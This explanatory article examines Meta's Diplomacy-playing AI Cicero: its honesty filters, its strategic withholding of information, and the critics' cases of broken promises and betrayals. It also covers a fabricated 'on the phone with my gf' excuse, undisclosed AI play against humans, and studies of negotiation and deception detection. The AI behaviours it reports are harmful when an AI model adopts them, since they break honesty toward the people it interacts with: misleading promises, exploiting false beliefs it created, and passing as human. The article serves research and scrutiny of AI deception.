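To catch such mistakes, the team trained 16 classifiers to tell real human messages from corrupted ones. They corrupted messages by, for example, swapping the names of countries or provinces, or blanking out half the words and having a weaker model fill them in. Some classifiers specialized in typical weaknesses of language models, such as counting, negation and explaining the reasons for a move. Cicero discarded a message if any classifier gave it a high enough probability of being nonsense.

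On a test set of 362 messages, the classifiers caught 83% of the nonsense. On the larger set that the team used for tuning, the classifiers blocked 63% of messages, although only 24% were nonsense, so they must have blocked over half of the sensible ones. This was acceptable because the language model could write another candidate. Blocking detailed plans while letting through bland messages like "ok" would have been a bigger problem. This doesn't seem to have happened much, as the median message became only 7% shorter.

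Another filter checked whether a message fit the intent behind it. Cicero predicted its own move from the conversation, first without the candidate message and then with it. If the message made the planned move noticeably less likely, Cicero discarded the message. For example, if England plans to move into Paris, a promise to support France into Burgundy should fail this check.

The researchers tested this filter on 1,013 messages from games that an early version of Cicero had played against people. Only 20 of the messages contradicted their intent, so about 98% were consistent with the plan before this filter removed anything. The filter caught 13 of the 20 (65%) and also removed 24% of the other messages. With so few contradictory messages to test on, the true catch rate could be quite different.

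Cicero also had simpler rules against insults, repeated messages, strings of very short messages, and subjects it had no information about, such as time zones and previous games.

### Withholding information without lying

A message can match Cicero's plan and still be a bad one to send. Cicero's developers compare this to honestly announcing in rock-paper-scissors that you are about to play rock. They therefore added a filter that estimated each message's strategic value.

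For this filter, the language model generated eight candidate messages. For each one, Cicero predicted how the recipient would move after reading it, then calculated the expected score of its own planned move against that predicted move. If the best and worst candidates differed enough (by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of 1.1), Cicero discarded the bottom three and picked one of the other five at random. The team set the thresholds so that Cicero would discard messages this way about 15% of the time.

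Suppose Cicero plays England and plans to send its army from Gascony to Paris. With invented numbers, say the plan is worth 0.24 if France leaves Paris empty and 0.18 if France defends it. Three of the candidate messages to France might be:

- England announces that it is moving to Paris. France defends Paris 90% of the time, so the message is worth about 0.19.
- England asks where France wants to go after Burgundy. France defends Paris 20% of the time, so the message is worth about 0.23.
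- England promises to support France into Burgundy. France defends Paris 5% of the time, so the message is worth about 0.24.

The value filter would probably discard the announcement, although it is completely honest. On its own, that filter would keep the false promise, which has the highest value. But the promise should fail the check against the intent, because it makes a move to Paris less likely. The question about Burgundy passes both filters. It isn't a lie, because it contains no false statement or promise, but it keeps France talking about Burgundy while England takes Paris.

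The language model also left things out even when the value filter played no part, presumably because human players do so too. Bakhtin and colleagues show what it wrote as England for several plans in the same position. In one plan, England takes Norway and also moves aggressively against Russia, into the Barents Sea. The model told Germany about both moves, but told Russia only that England might put an army in Norway, and asked whether that was a problem. It sent Russia exactly the same message under a plan with no move to the Barents Sea, so Russia could not have known from the message which plan England had.

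Brown confirmed to Popular Science that Cicero "will strategically leave out information". It did this with allies as well as victims, because an ally who knew all its plans could betray it more easily.

To test the value filter, the team showed expert players pairs of messages, one the filter had accepted and one it had rejected. When the experts had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, which is only modestly better than chance. The filter mainly kept Cicero from making its worst blunders, and the team deliberately chose not to have Cicero always send the highest-scoring message.

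Cicero could also mislead people by changing its plan. Each message had to fit the plan Cicero held when it was sent, but no filter required Cicero to tell France that it had since dropped a plan it described a minute earlier. *Notes on Meta’s Diplomacy-Playing AI* points out that, to the other player, this can look just like lying. The developers, again as MetaAI_Official, maintained that Cicero did not intentionally lie. Critics later disputed this claim using the records of its games.

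### No model of long-term trust

Cicero scored messages only by their effect on the current turn. Suppose Cicero is playing England and has two possible messages to France, both equally likely to keep Paris undefended. One is a vague remark about Burgundy, and the other is a solemn assurance, which France will remember for the rest of the game. The value filter gives both the same score because it doesn't account for the risk of losing France as an ally. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that a system that modeled relationships over a whole game might use dialogue more strategically.

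This limitation seems to have been one reason for making Cicero honest. *Notes on Meta’s Diplomacy-Playing AI* quotes Adam Lerer, another of its developers, as saying that the team abandoned deception partly because Cicero was bad at judging how much a particular lie would hurt its ability to cooperate later. A player who can't estimate the harm from a lie will probably lie too often, so a general rule against lying may work better than deciding case by case.

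When Meta AI announced Cicero, it made the stronger claim that Cicero could work out that it would need a particular player's support later in the game, and then plan how to win that player over. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's account, which is probably the better guide to what the system computed.

Cicero could discuss long-term plans. In a test game as Austria, it discussed with Italy whether to attack Turkey or head west, and recommended a well-known attack on Turkey. But its intents extended only to the next movement turn, and the moves for future turns came from a model that imitated humans rather than from the planner. Cicero could therefore propose a lasting alliance the way human players do, but without having calculated what the alliance would be worth or what it would lose by breaking it.

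## Did Cicero lie to its allies and betray them?

Cicero betrayed allies by breaking promises and attacking players it had agreed to work with. Whether it also lied to them is harder to settle. Its developers said it meant its promises when it made them, but critics have found exchanges in which that is hard to believe.

### What Meta claimed

The most careful claim is in the Cicero paper, where Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had reached human-level performance while controlling Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In the next paragraph, they acknowledged that Cicero occasionally sent messages that "contradicted its plans".

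Members of the team made stronger claims in public. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta's new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes a tweet in which Mike Lewis, one of the developers, called Cicero "designed to never intentionally backstab" but added that "sometimes it changes its mind...". In the team's Reddit session in December 2022, a member posting as MetaAI_Official and signing as AM wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents", although it may not follow through on what it has discussed. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy champion on the team, added that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, and that one could see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

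Meta AI's website also advertised "use of honesty" as one of Cicero's strengths. Press coverage left out most of the qualifications. Vice called Cicero "totally honest". The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* said that Cicero, unlike human players, does not renege on its deals, which is more than Lewis or Goff had claimed.

The Reddit answers are about lying, while Lewis's tweet is about betrayal, which Diplomacy players call stabbing or backstabbing. Cicero may not have lied if it changed its mind after promising support, but attacking the ally is still a betrayal. If Cicero's planner switches from supporting an ally to attacking it, the attack is as intentional as anything else Cicero does, because the planner selected it. The tweet is defensible only if "intentionally backstab" means offering friendship with an attack already planned.

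### The promise to England in game 438141

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) examined the transcripts of Cicero's games in *AI Deception*, a survey of AI systems that deceive people, and concluded that Meta's claims were untrue. They argue that a commitment is honest only if the player is sincere when making it and then keeps it, and that Cicero failed on both counts.

Their main evidence comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France against humans and won with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up.

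Park, Goldstein and colleagues give the fullest account in the version of their paper published in the journal *Patterns* in 2024. Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany on a "Sealion", the players' name for a joint French and German attack on England, and they decided to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would support an English move from the North Sea into Belgium. Once England was convinced, Cicero reported back to Germany. *We need to talk about Cicero*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes Cicero telling Germany, "England thinks I'm supporting him". At the end of the turn, Cicero attacked England in Belgium instead of supporting it.

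The 2023 version describes the promise differently. There, Cicero tells England that it will defend England if anyone invades the North Sea.

In both versions, Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind can't explain it, because Cicero planned with Germany to betray England before making its deal with England.

This argument is weaker than it looks because Cicero replanned after every message. It sent and received an average of 292 messages per game, and a full league game had 16 turns with negotiation, so it replanned about 18 times per turn. It may have planned an attack on England, dropped that plan, promised support, and then returned to the attack.

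If the 2024 account of the promise is right, Cicero may have changed its plan only once. French support for an English move into Belgium is compatible with a German move into the North Sea, which the English unit would just have left. Cicero could have discussed the German move with Germany and the support with England, and meant both, before it decided to attack Belgium. The offer of support would still have been a dirty trick, because it would have drawn England out of the sea that Germany was about to enter, but it would have been sincere. The 2023 account is harder to explain this way, because a promise to defend England against an invasion of the North Sea conflicts with helping Germany to invade it.

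Cicero may also have had no single plan. Bakhtin and colleagues write that the machines for its different conversations worked "wholly independently", and that a separate machine updated the orders. The planning also involved random sampling. So the machine writing to England could have planned to support England while the machine writing to Germany planned an attack.

Finally, the promise may have contradicted Cicero's plan, which would make it a lie. In the test of the filter meant to catch such messages, 7 of the roughly 760 messages that passed (0.9%) still contradicted the plan. At this rate, Cicero would have sent about one such message per league game. This estimate is very rough because it rests on seven messages from an early version of Cicero, and some of the contradictions were probably trivial. But it suggests that we should expect an occasional false promise from Cicero's design,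 even if nobody intended it.

We can't determine which explanation is right from the messages and orders alone. We would also need to know Cicero's plan when it wrote to England. Goff's remark suggests that the team could look at such plans, but it dates from 2022, before Park and colleagues published their cases, so it doesn't address this game.

What happened after the promise is much clearer. By the time Cicero told Germany that England "thinks" it had French support, Cicero had apparently dropped the promise. The language model could write this because its input included Cicero's conversations with all the other players. Cicero caused England's mistake, described it to Germany, and then took advantage of it. *We need to talk about Cicero* grants that every message may have matched Cicero's plan at the time, but calls this an absurd way to think about deception. That seems right if deception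 includes leaving someone with a false belief that you created. Whether Cicero lied in the narrower sense remains open.

### Two broken agreements

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England to create a demilitarized zone, an area that both players promise to keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England.

In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked the human playing Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. Russia asked why, and said Austria was now obviously a threat to everyone. Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to "take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and stab me". Park and colleagues credit Belfield, a Cambridge researcher, with noticing this exchange.

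Replanning can explain both cases. Cicero may have made the agreements without planning to attack, and then found a better move. If so, it broke its promises and betrayed its partners, but didn't lie to them.

It is less clear that Cicero ever intended to keep the agreement with Russia. A non-aggression agreement can last for years of the game, but Cicero's intents reached no further than the next movement turn, so it had no plan either to keep or to break its promise about later years. *We need to talk about Cicero* cites a reader's comment that a promise to keep Galicia demilitarized may be just the phrase that winning players tend to use in such a position, rather than a commitment. That seems about right for long-term promises, but it goes too far for promises about the current turn, which Cicero did base on its planned moves.

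Cicero's explanation to Russia has a similar problem. A human who gave this answer would be reporting a motive, fear of a Russian attack. Cicero's language model received the planned moves but not the planner's reasons for them. Bakhtin and colleagues say that Cicero had limited ability to control its explanations of its own actions. The planner may well have predicted a Russian attack, in which case the explanation was accurate. But the language model would probably have written something similar either way, because people justify stabs like this.

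### An excuse for a ten-minute absence

In the third kind of case, Cicero said something false about itself, unrelated to any promise. Its infrastructure once went down for ten minutes, and it could not play. When it came back, a human player asked where it had been, and Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its "gf" (girlfriend). Emily Dinan, one of the developers, posted the exchange on social media.

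Replanning doesn't explain the message about a phone call, because it was already false when Cicero sent it. The filter that compared messages with Cicero's planned moves couldn't catch it, since a phone call isn't a move.

The developers knew about this weakness. The supplement to their paper describes the language model as prone to making things up about its personal life, earlier games and problems with the website. The model had learned to chat about these subjects because human players often do, but it had no information about them. The team's filter for such subjects, which blocked about 100 words and phrases, missed the message about a girlfriend. In a sample of 1,330 messages, it stopped ten.

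In the 2023 version of their paper, Park and colleagues call this a "bald-faced lie" and suggest that it may have helped Cicero by making the other player trust it as a fellow human. A person who invented a girlfriend to explain an absence would be lying, but nothing suggests that Cicero contained the true explanation and chose to hide it. Its language model produced a likely human answer to a question about where a player had been. "Fabrication" would be a more accurate word than "lie", although the answer still misled the player who read it.

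### Is a promise honest if a better move can cancel it?

Even if every promise Cicero made matched its plan when it sent the message, Park and colleagues would not call its commitments honest unless it also kept them.

*We need to talk about Cicero* argues that this standard is too strict, using the example of two people who plan to rent an apartment together. If one of them has already signed a lease elsewhere but lets the other go on believing in the plan, that is deception. If both sincerely want to live together, but a week after they sign the lease one of them gets a dream job in another town and pulls out, that person has broken a commitment but hasn't deceived anyone, at least if they tell the other promptly.

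Cicero's changes of plan differed from the job offer in important ways. The person with the dream job has a serious, unforeseeable reason to change plans, whereas in the worked example with Cicero's final rule for choosing moves, an expected gain of just 0.007 was enough for it to drop the move that fitted its dialogue. The essay points out that Cicero did not warn the other player when it changed its plan, and argues that we wouldn't normally say that someone who changes course every few seconds has an intention at all.

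A promise is useful to an ally mainly because it restrains the person who makes it. If England promises to support France, France wants to know that England will do so even if it finds a slightly better move. Cicero's promises restrained it very little, because it gave little weight to consistency with its dialogue and none to keeping an ally's trust in later turns. When Cicero wrote "I'll support you", it was predicting its own move more than committing to it.

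Cicero's messages were largely honest in the sense that most of them matched its plans when it sent them. But its partners could not count on its word, because its plans could change after it made a promise. How much this mattered in practice depends on how often that happened.

### Lying is allowed in Diplomacy

Park and colleagues mainly object that Meta described Cicero as honest when it wasn't, and they use the case to argue that developers can try to build an honest system and fail. Everyone who plays Diplomacy has agreed to a game in which others may lie to them. That is a good defense against the charge that Cicero wronged England, but it doesn't address Park and colleagues' objection. *We need to talk about Cicero* similarly argues that lying in such a game is banal at worst, but that explaining it away would be a terrible habit for AI developers in general.

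The defense is also hard to reconcile with what the developers said about good play. In the Reddit session, AM wrote that the best players lie very infrequently, because lying destroys the trust they have built. If so, lying isn't normal at the level Cicero was meant to reach, even though many players do it.

A stronger defense is that Cicero had no goal of deceiving anyone. A developer who signed as NB wrote, again as MetaAI_Official, that Cicero always tries to maximize its own score, with a penalty for play that isn't humanlike. Neither the score nor the penalty rewards creating false beliefs in other players. Cicero's self-play training also contained no messages, so it could not have learned there that false promises help it win. Park and colleagues say that Cicero learned to deceive, and call it "an expert liar". This suggests that Cicero became good at deception because deception helped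 it win, which doesn't fit how it was trained. A more likely explanation is that the language model learned from people how to make promises, the planner learned when attacks are worthwhile, and nothing made the planner keep promises from earlier in the turn.

Park and colleagues can reply that their definition doesn't require a goal of deceiving. They define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and winning at Diplomacy is such an outcome. They also ask whether people would call the same behavior deceptive in a human. Cicero's design gave it a mild incentive to keep other players uninformed, since its filter for strategic value favored messages that encouraged them to make mistakes that helped Cicero.

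But the definition requires the behavior to be systematic, and the evidence for this is thin. In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues concede that the word is subjective and that they use their definition more as a guide than as a strict standard. They also write that Cicero "systematically betrayed its allies" and showed "a clear pattern" of failing to keep commitments. These are claims about frequency, but the paper supports them with only about half a dozen cases, including two more examples of premeditated deception in its supplement. It gives no count of the promises that Cicero made and kept, and no comparison with human players. One clear case would refute a claim that Cicero never betrays anyone, but not the claim that it is "largely honest". USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) reports that a later study, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, found Cicero less deceptive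 than humans.

For the same reason, we should be cautious about Park and colleagues' claim that repeated deception helped Cicero win game 438141. It may have, but Cicero was also a very strong tactical player, and nobody knows how the game would have gone if it had kept its word to England.

None of this suggests that Meta hid the evidence, since the critics relied largely on game data that Meta itself had released. *We need to talk about Cicero* calls it very unlikely that the team noticed all these incidents and chose to leave them out. It does suggest, explicitly as speculation, that the developers were willfully naive about how much their talk of "changes of mind" would excuse.

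### Opponents who did not know they were playing an AI

Cicero's 82 opponents in the league also mistakenly thought they were playing only against people. Nobody told them that one of their opponents was an AI, although the website, webDiplomacy, tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes let people play against AI.

Bakhtin and colleagues give two reasons for not telling players that Cicero was an AI. They wanted to see how well it could pass as a human when players had no warning, and they expected that telling people would make the evaluation unfair. People talk to machines differently than to each other, and a known AI player may find it much harder, or much easier, to get allies. In the team's earlier no-press experiments, several players said they had tried to identify the program so they could attack it.

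The league games ran from August 19 to October 13, 2022. After the experiments ended, the team told all participants that they had played with an AI, gave them ways to contact the researchers, and asked for permission to publish their conversations with Cicero.

No message during the games indicated that a player thought they were facing an AI. In a chat after one game, a player mentioned that one of Cicero's accounts might be a bot, but the remark didn't lead the others to discover that it was. The researchers suspect that the five-minute turns helped conceal Cicero, since people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

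A fair evaluation is a good reason for secrecy. If players had ganged up on Cicero because it was an AI, its results would have been a poor measure of its ability to negotiate. Wanting to see whether it could pass as human is a more awkward reason, because it makes the players' false belief part of what the experiment measures. The rules of Diplomacy do little to justify this, since someone who agrees that other players may lie about an attack on Belgium hasn't agreed to spend two hours confiding in a research system. The team asked for consent to publish the conversations, but only after the players had taken part.

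The girlfriend excuse also went further than failing to mention that Cicero was an AI, because it implied that Cicero had a human life. The Cicero team didn't plan that message and had tried to block messages like it. But when a system imitates human players and its opponents believe it is human, they will sometimes ask it questions that it can't answer both truthfully and in character.

Both sides see some value in having AI systems disclose that they are AI outside research. Bakhtin and colleagues, discussing how others might misuse systems like Cicero, mention rules that require bots to identify themselves in commercial or political settings. Park and colleagues want "bot-or-not" laws, which would require a clear distinction between AI systems and humans.

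The secrecy also affects how to interpret Cicero's results. An article in The Conversation argued that honesty works in Diplomacy only as long as opponents don't know that you will never betray them, and that players who knew how Cicero worked could exploit it. Cicero was less faithful than that article assumed, so leaving a border undefended would have been a risky way to exploit it. But anonymity probably protected Cicero from grudges. The site hid usernames during games, and two people who played 11 games each with Cicero couldn't tell which opponent it was, so they couldn't hold any broken promise against it in the next game.

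## Does negotiating well help an AI system win?

Cicero negotiated with people and outscored most of them, but it also planned its moves better than most people do, so its results alone don't show which skill mattered more. Researchers have tried to separate the two, for example by silencing Cicero or by having it advise human players, and most of their findings suggest that its moves mattered more.

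### What the league results show

Bakhtin and colleagues report that Cicero's mean score was 25.8% across 40 league games, while its 82 opponents averaged 12.4%. Cicero sent 5,277 messages during the games, which took 72 hours in total. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn. Every game ended by the close of the game year 1908 and used sum-of-squares scoring.

The seven scores in a game add up to 100%, so if Cicero averaged 25.8%, the other six players must have averaged 12.4%. An equal share, 14.3%, is a more informative comparison, and Cicero scored 1.8 times that.

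Cicero ranked 10th of all 83 participants, but six of the nine people above it had played only one game. Among the 46 participants who played more than one game, it ranked fourth, which put it in the top 10%. Among the 19 who played at least five games, it ranked second, behind a person whose average score was 35% over 11 games. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants within the league.

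In Meta's simulated games, the score of a program that averaged about 26% had a standard deviation of around 25 points. If league games varied as much, Cicero's average over 40 games has a standard error of about 4 points. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain why Cicero scored more than an equal share, but it played too few games for its exact rank to mean much.

Cicero's results don't separate the effect of talk from the effect of moves, because it used both in every game. Diplodocus-High averaged a score of 27% against people in no-press games, where players can't talk, so strong moves alone can earn that kind of score there. But they might not earn as much in a full-press game, where six people can plan together and leave out a seventh player who stays silent.

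The five-minute turns may also have helped Cicero. Players usually negotiate in more detail when they have more time, and Bakhtin and colleagues expect such games to be harder for a system like Cicero.

### Taking the messages away

To measure the effect of talk, Bakhtin and colleagues computed the orders Cicero would have given before any messages on each turn of the league games, and compared them with its final orders. They counted how often a support order between Cicero and another player matched the move that the supported unit actually made. This happened 2.1 times per game with the orders from before the talks and 2.6 times with the final orders. The figure was 1.6 for Diplodocus-High, which ignores messages, and 3.5 for the human players. So talking helped Cicero coordinate, though it still coordinated less well than people do. The comparison doesn't show how many points the extra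 half a support per game was worth.

In simulated games, Cicero did worse without negotiating. A version that neither sent messages nor took them into account got 10.5% of the total score against six ordinary Ciceros, about a quarter less than the 14.3% that a seventh ordinary Cicero would get. Against six bots that imitated human play, the same change cut Cicero's score from 32.0% to 10.8%, but this drop exaggerates the value of negotiating because the bots were friendly to anyone who wrote to them a lot.

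Wongkamjan and colleagues found a smaller effect in 180 games that Cicero played against itself. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. The three talked normally in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from old games. The three copies did not do significantly better with either kind of real message than with random ones. The researchers estimate that messages about game actions, the better of the two kinds, added 0.2 supply centers, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

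They conclude that tactics drive Cicero's results. That is probably right, but the 95% interval for the 0.2-center estimate runs from −0.5 to 0.9. Since a player holds just under five centers on average, that range doesn't rule out a useful effect. The setups also differ, because most of the table was silent in these games, whereas a lone silent player among six talkers misses every deal at the table.

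General-purpose language models don't always benefit from negotiating either. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of planning and social reasoning tests, had several models play four-player Diplomacy with and without negotiation. OpenAI's o1 finished with 17 supply centers without negotiation and 10 with it, and o1-preview fell from 15 to 11. GPT-4o rose from 15 to 17, and Claude 3.5 Haiku from 0 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 stayed at 16.

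Oddly, o1 was also the most persuasive model by one measure, since other players accepted 67% of its proposals, compared with 37% to 48% for the other models. The paper suggests that negotiation disrupts the planning of models that otherwise plan well. Or o1 may have been too peaceful to capture many centers, since it sent about nine peaceful messages for every hostile one. Differences of one or two centers could be due to chance. The models date from 2024 and early 2025.

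### Twenty-four games between people and Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 24 games to see how well Cicero negotiates with people. They recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 per game. Each game had two to four people, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. Across all the games, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Most games lasted 14 movement turns, with ten minutes for each. Unlike in Meta's league, the players knew they would face an AI.

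Before each round of talks, players entered their planned moves. They then marked every message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and every message they received as true or a lie. The researchers logged Cicero's intents.

To find promises in the messages, the researchers used abstract meaning representation (AMR), a notation for who does what to whom. Annotators translated 8,878 utterances from earlier human games into AMR by hand. About half contained nothing about moves. The researchers then trained a model to translate new messages, so that a program could check promised moves against each player's final orders. The program also counted a persuasion as successful when a player made a suggested move that they had not planned before the talks.

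Cicero was clearly the stronger player. It won 20 of the 24 games, compared with the 14 or so it would have won if everyone had been equally good, given that it held 59% of the seats. As Austria, it finished with 7.9 centers on average, while people finished with 1.0. The averages were nearly equal for Italy (4.1 and 3.9), which, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues, requires careful coordination between armies and fleets.

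The messages gave these results:

| Sender and recipient | Broken promises per 100 messages | Attempts at persuasion that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human to human | 1.5 | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2 | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.76 | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57 | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer promises per message than people did, but it sent about 205 messages per seat per game, compared with 107 for people. It therefore broke about 1.3 promises per seat per game, nearly the same as the 1.4 for people. The share of promises that each side broke would be a better measure, but the study doesn't report it.

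The counts are also rough. Experts checked 4,792 messages. The program had flagged 39 of them as broken promises, but only 20 were, and it had missed another 8. It also can't detect a broken alliance if nobody promised a specific move. In one game, a human playing Italy agreed in bad faith to an alliance with Cicero's Turkey, and the program had no promised move to check. So the finding that Cicero was less deceptive than people is less certain than it sounds. The cases Park and colleagues collected show that Cicero's broken promises could be serious, but the counts provide no evidence that it broke promises more often than people do.

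People marked 318 of their own messages as lies, including 5.3% of those they sent to Cicero and 2.0% of those they sent to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues think players lied to Cicero more often because they expected it not to hold grudges, which is a fair guess about a system that doesn't model long-term trust. There is no comparable figure for Cicero's lies because nobody labeled its messages when it sent them.

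Lies and broken promises overlapped less than one might expect. In a sample of human messages, experts judged 16 to be deceptive, but the senders had marked only three of them as lies. A player controlling France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy. Some of these players may have meant what they wrote and changed their minds later, as Cicero's developers said Cicero did. Neither measure covers information that a player withholds.

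People suspected Cicero more than they suspected each other. They took 14.4% of its messages for lies, but only 7.1% of each other's. In a survey with 42 responses, 45% agreed that the human players communicated transparently, and 17% said so of the AI players. This suspicion may be partly prejudice against a player they knew was an AI, and it would have made negotiating harder for Cicero.

People and Cicero both tried to persuade someone in about 8% of their messages, but people succeeded with other people about twice as often as Cicero did. This may be partly because players distrusted Cicero. The way Cicero picks proposals could also matter, because it only suggests moves that it predicts the recipient is reasonably likely to make. A proposal doesn't count as persuasion if the recipient was already planning the move, so a player who proposes surprising moves has more chances to succeed.

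Cicero can change a person's mind. In one of Meta's test games, Cicero, playing France, wanted to keep Tunis, which Turkey was demanding. It pointed out that Turkey could take Serbia and Rome instead. Turkey objected that those were impossible targets, but agreed after Cicero laid out the fleet moves needed to reach Rome. But Turkey's player was one of the researchers, who picked this exchange as a successful example.

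Wongkamjan and colleagues say that people can reliably identify Cicero. They measure this with the F-score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of a player's accusations that are correct with the share of AI players they find. The average rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. For people playing against Cicero for the first time, it reached 0.77.

However, about two thirds of each person's opponents were copies of Cicero. If the score measures how well people identified Cicero, someone who accused every opponent would get about 0.8. The score may have risen during the game because people learned to recognize Cicero, or because they became more willing to accuse opponents. The result still shows that Cicero passed as human in the league partly because nobody was looking for an AI.

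### Advice about moves and advice about messages

In these games, Cicero always wrote its own messages and chose its own moves. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, separated the two by turning Cicero into an adviser for human players, called Pholus. Pholus showed a player the moves or messages that Cicero would choose in that position, and updated them whenever the player sent a message.

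The experiment had 12 games with 41 players, some of whom had never played Diplomacy. Each turn, every player was randomly assigned to get advice about moves, advice about messages, both, or neither. This means differences between these settings can't simply reflect better players using more advice.

Players gained the most centers when they had both move and message advice. They did slightly better than average with move advice alone and slightly worse than average with message advice alone. Having no advice reduced their gains by around 0.05 centers per turn. The regression behind these figures doesn't seem to estimate the effects separately for novices.

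Novices accepted 33% of the suggested moves but only 6% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6% of the moves and 3% of the messages. In five games, novices received both kinds of advice on some turns. Only one of these novices was eliminated early, whereas three or four players are eliminated in a typical game. In the other four games, the novices finished with more centers than they had started with. These results are encouraging, but there was no control group.

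The low acceptance rate for messages understates their influence a little, because players often rewrote a suggestion in their own words. But many players found that the messages didn't fit their alliances or plans. In one game, Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it again. When Russia asked about the attack, Pholus suggested excuses, such as "I thought you were lying". Italy's player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and held the city.

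Cicero's messages seem to be of little use without its moves. But Gu and colleagues looked only at centers gained or lost in the same turn, so they would have missed the benefit of a message that secured an ally's help three turns later. Their experiment is therefore better at detecting the value of a good move than the value of a good relationship.

### Which ways of negotiating go with success?

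In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, Li, Ng and colleagues (2025) looked at what successful human players write. They adapted eight tactics from earlier research and had a language model label each message with the tactics it used.

To check the AI judge, three of the researchers labeled 128 messages. They used Gwet's AC1 to measure agreement. It corrects for chance, equals 1 for perfect agreement, and suits data like these, in which most labels are "no". Their agreement with each other was 0.68, so even experts often disagreed. The models judged poorly without instructions, better with detailed instructions, and better still with examples added. The best judge was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, which agreed with the experts much better than crowd workers had. It did well on apologies and compliments but had more trouble with personal thoughts.

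The judge then labeled the messages from 4,000 human games on webDiplomacy. The table shows how each tactic relates to the number of centers a player gained that year, first on its own and then in a regression that includes the other tactics and how much the player wrote.

| Tactic | What the message does | Correlation | Regression coefficient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Game move | discusses a move or plan | 0.24 | 0.54 |
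| Rapport | builds trust between the two players | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Share information | passes on news about a third player | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Reasoning | explains or justifies a move | 0.18 | −0.18 |
| Apologies | expresses regret | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Compliment | praises the recipient | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Reassurance | comforts the recipient about their position | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| Personal thoughts | shares opinions or feelings | 0.13 | −0.05 |

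Considered separately, each of the eight tactics correlates positively with success, but only weakly, with the strongest correlation accounting for less than 6% of the variation in gains. Players who use more of any tactic also tend to write more in general. Once the regression accounts for this, only discussing moves and building rapport are still clearly associated with gains.

Li and colleagues group the tactics by Aristotle's three kinds of persuasion, and conclude from the regression that appeals to credibility and logic work best while players distrust appeals to emotion. This conclusion doesn't fit the regression results, because reasoning, the only tactic they class as logic, has a negative coefficient, and rapport, which they class as emotion, has the second-highest positive one.

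Among players with five centers, eventual winners used about 20 tactics per year and losers about 12.5. The difference was not significant among players with three centers.

These are all correlations, and the cause could easily run the other way. A player with a willing partner and a weak neighbor has plenty of moves to discuss, while a player under attack from everyone has few partners left to write to. Comparing players with equal numbers of centers removes some of this problem but not all of it, because five centers with a loyal ally is a much better position than five centers without one.

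The study then tested three open-weight language models, each of which wrote replies in 1,000 situations from human games. Magistral, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, came closest to human players in its mix of tactics. A small Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 was furthest from them, differing most in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three models were poor at imitating how people share personal thoughts and reassure each other. They also wrote stock phrases about continuing to work together where people teased each other, hedged or admitted to being unsure.

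Li and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from turns associated with a gain in supply centers. This moved all three models closer to the human mix of tactics, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but the changes were small. The cosine distance between the model's mix and the human one fell by 2.2 percentage points for the DeepSeek-trained model and 0.7 for Magistral. Some of the models' vocabulary became less like that of human players. The researchers didn't test the models in games, so nobody knows whether the fine-tuned versions would win more, and imitating successful players' messages may not help a model that can't find their moves.

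### What a clean test would vary

The most direct test would have the same planner play games against people, with each game randomly assigned to let it negotiate normally or send no messages. A third version that sent only bland replies would be useful, because people may attack a player just for being silent. Opponents should not know which version they face, and the test should measure the final score, so that any benefits of trust have time to appear. Wongkamjan and colleagues planned a step toward this test, with five to ten games in which Cicero could only send messages about moves.

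Five to ten games would be far too few to detect anything but a huge effect. In Meta's simulations, Cicero scored 3.8 points lower against copies of itself when it was silent. If games against people vary as much as those did, an experiment would need over 300 games with Cicero silent and over 300 with it talking to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that size. Randomizing every turn, as Gu and colleagues did, yields more data per game but misses delayed effects.

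Another useful experiment would vary the negotiator and keep the planner the same. Expert players could write their own messages but play the moves that Cicero's planner chose with those messages as input. If they scored much higher than Cicero did with its own messages, that would show that better negotiation can still raise scores a lot when the moves are already very good.

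## Can a lie or a coming betrayal be detected from the messages?

A lie or a coming betrayal can sometimes be detected from the messages, but not reliably. In games between humans, the way two allies write to each other changes slightly before one betrays the other. People miss about four in five of the lies they receive, and programs trained on the messages do about as well. A newer method also calculates who would gain if a promise were false. It is usually right when it flags a message, but it misses most lies.

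### How allies write before one of them attacks

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) studied 145,000 messages from 249 online games. They couldn't know what the players intended, so they defined friendship and betrayal by the players' orders. Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other's units at least twice in a row over at least three seasons. A betrayal occurred when such a friendship ended in at least two hostile acts, such as an invasion or support for the other player's enemy. The betrayer was the player who committed the first of these acts.

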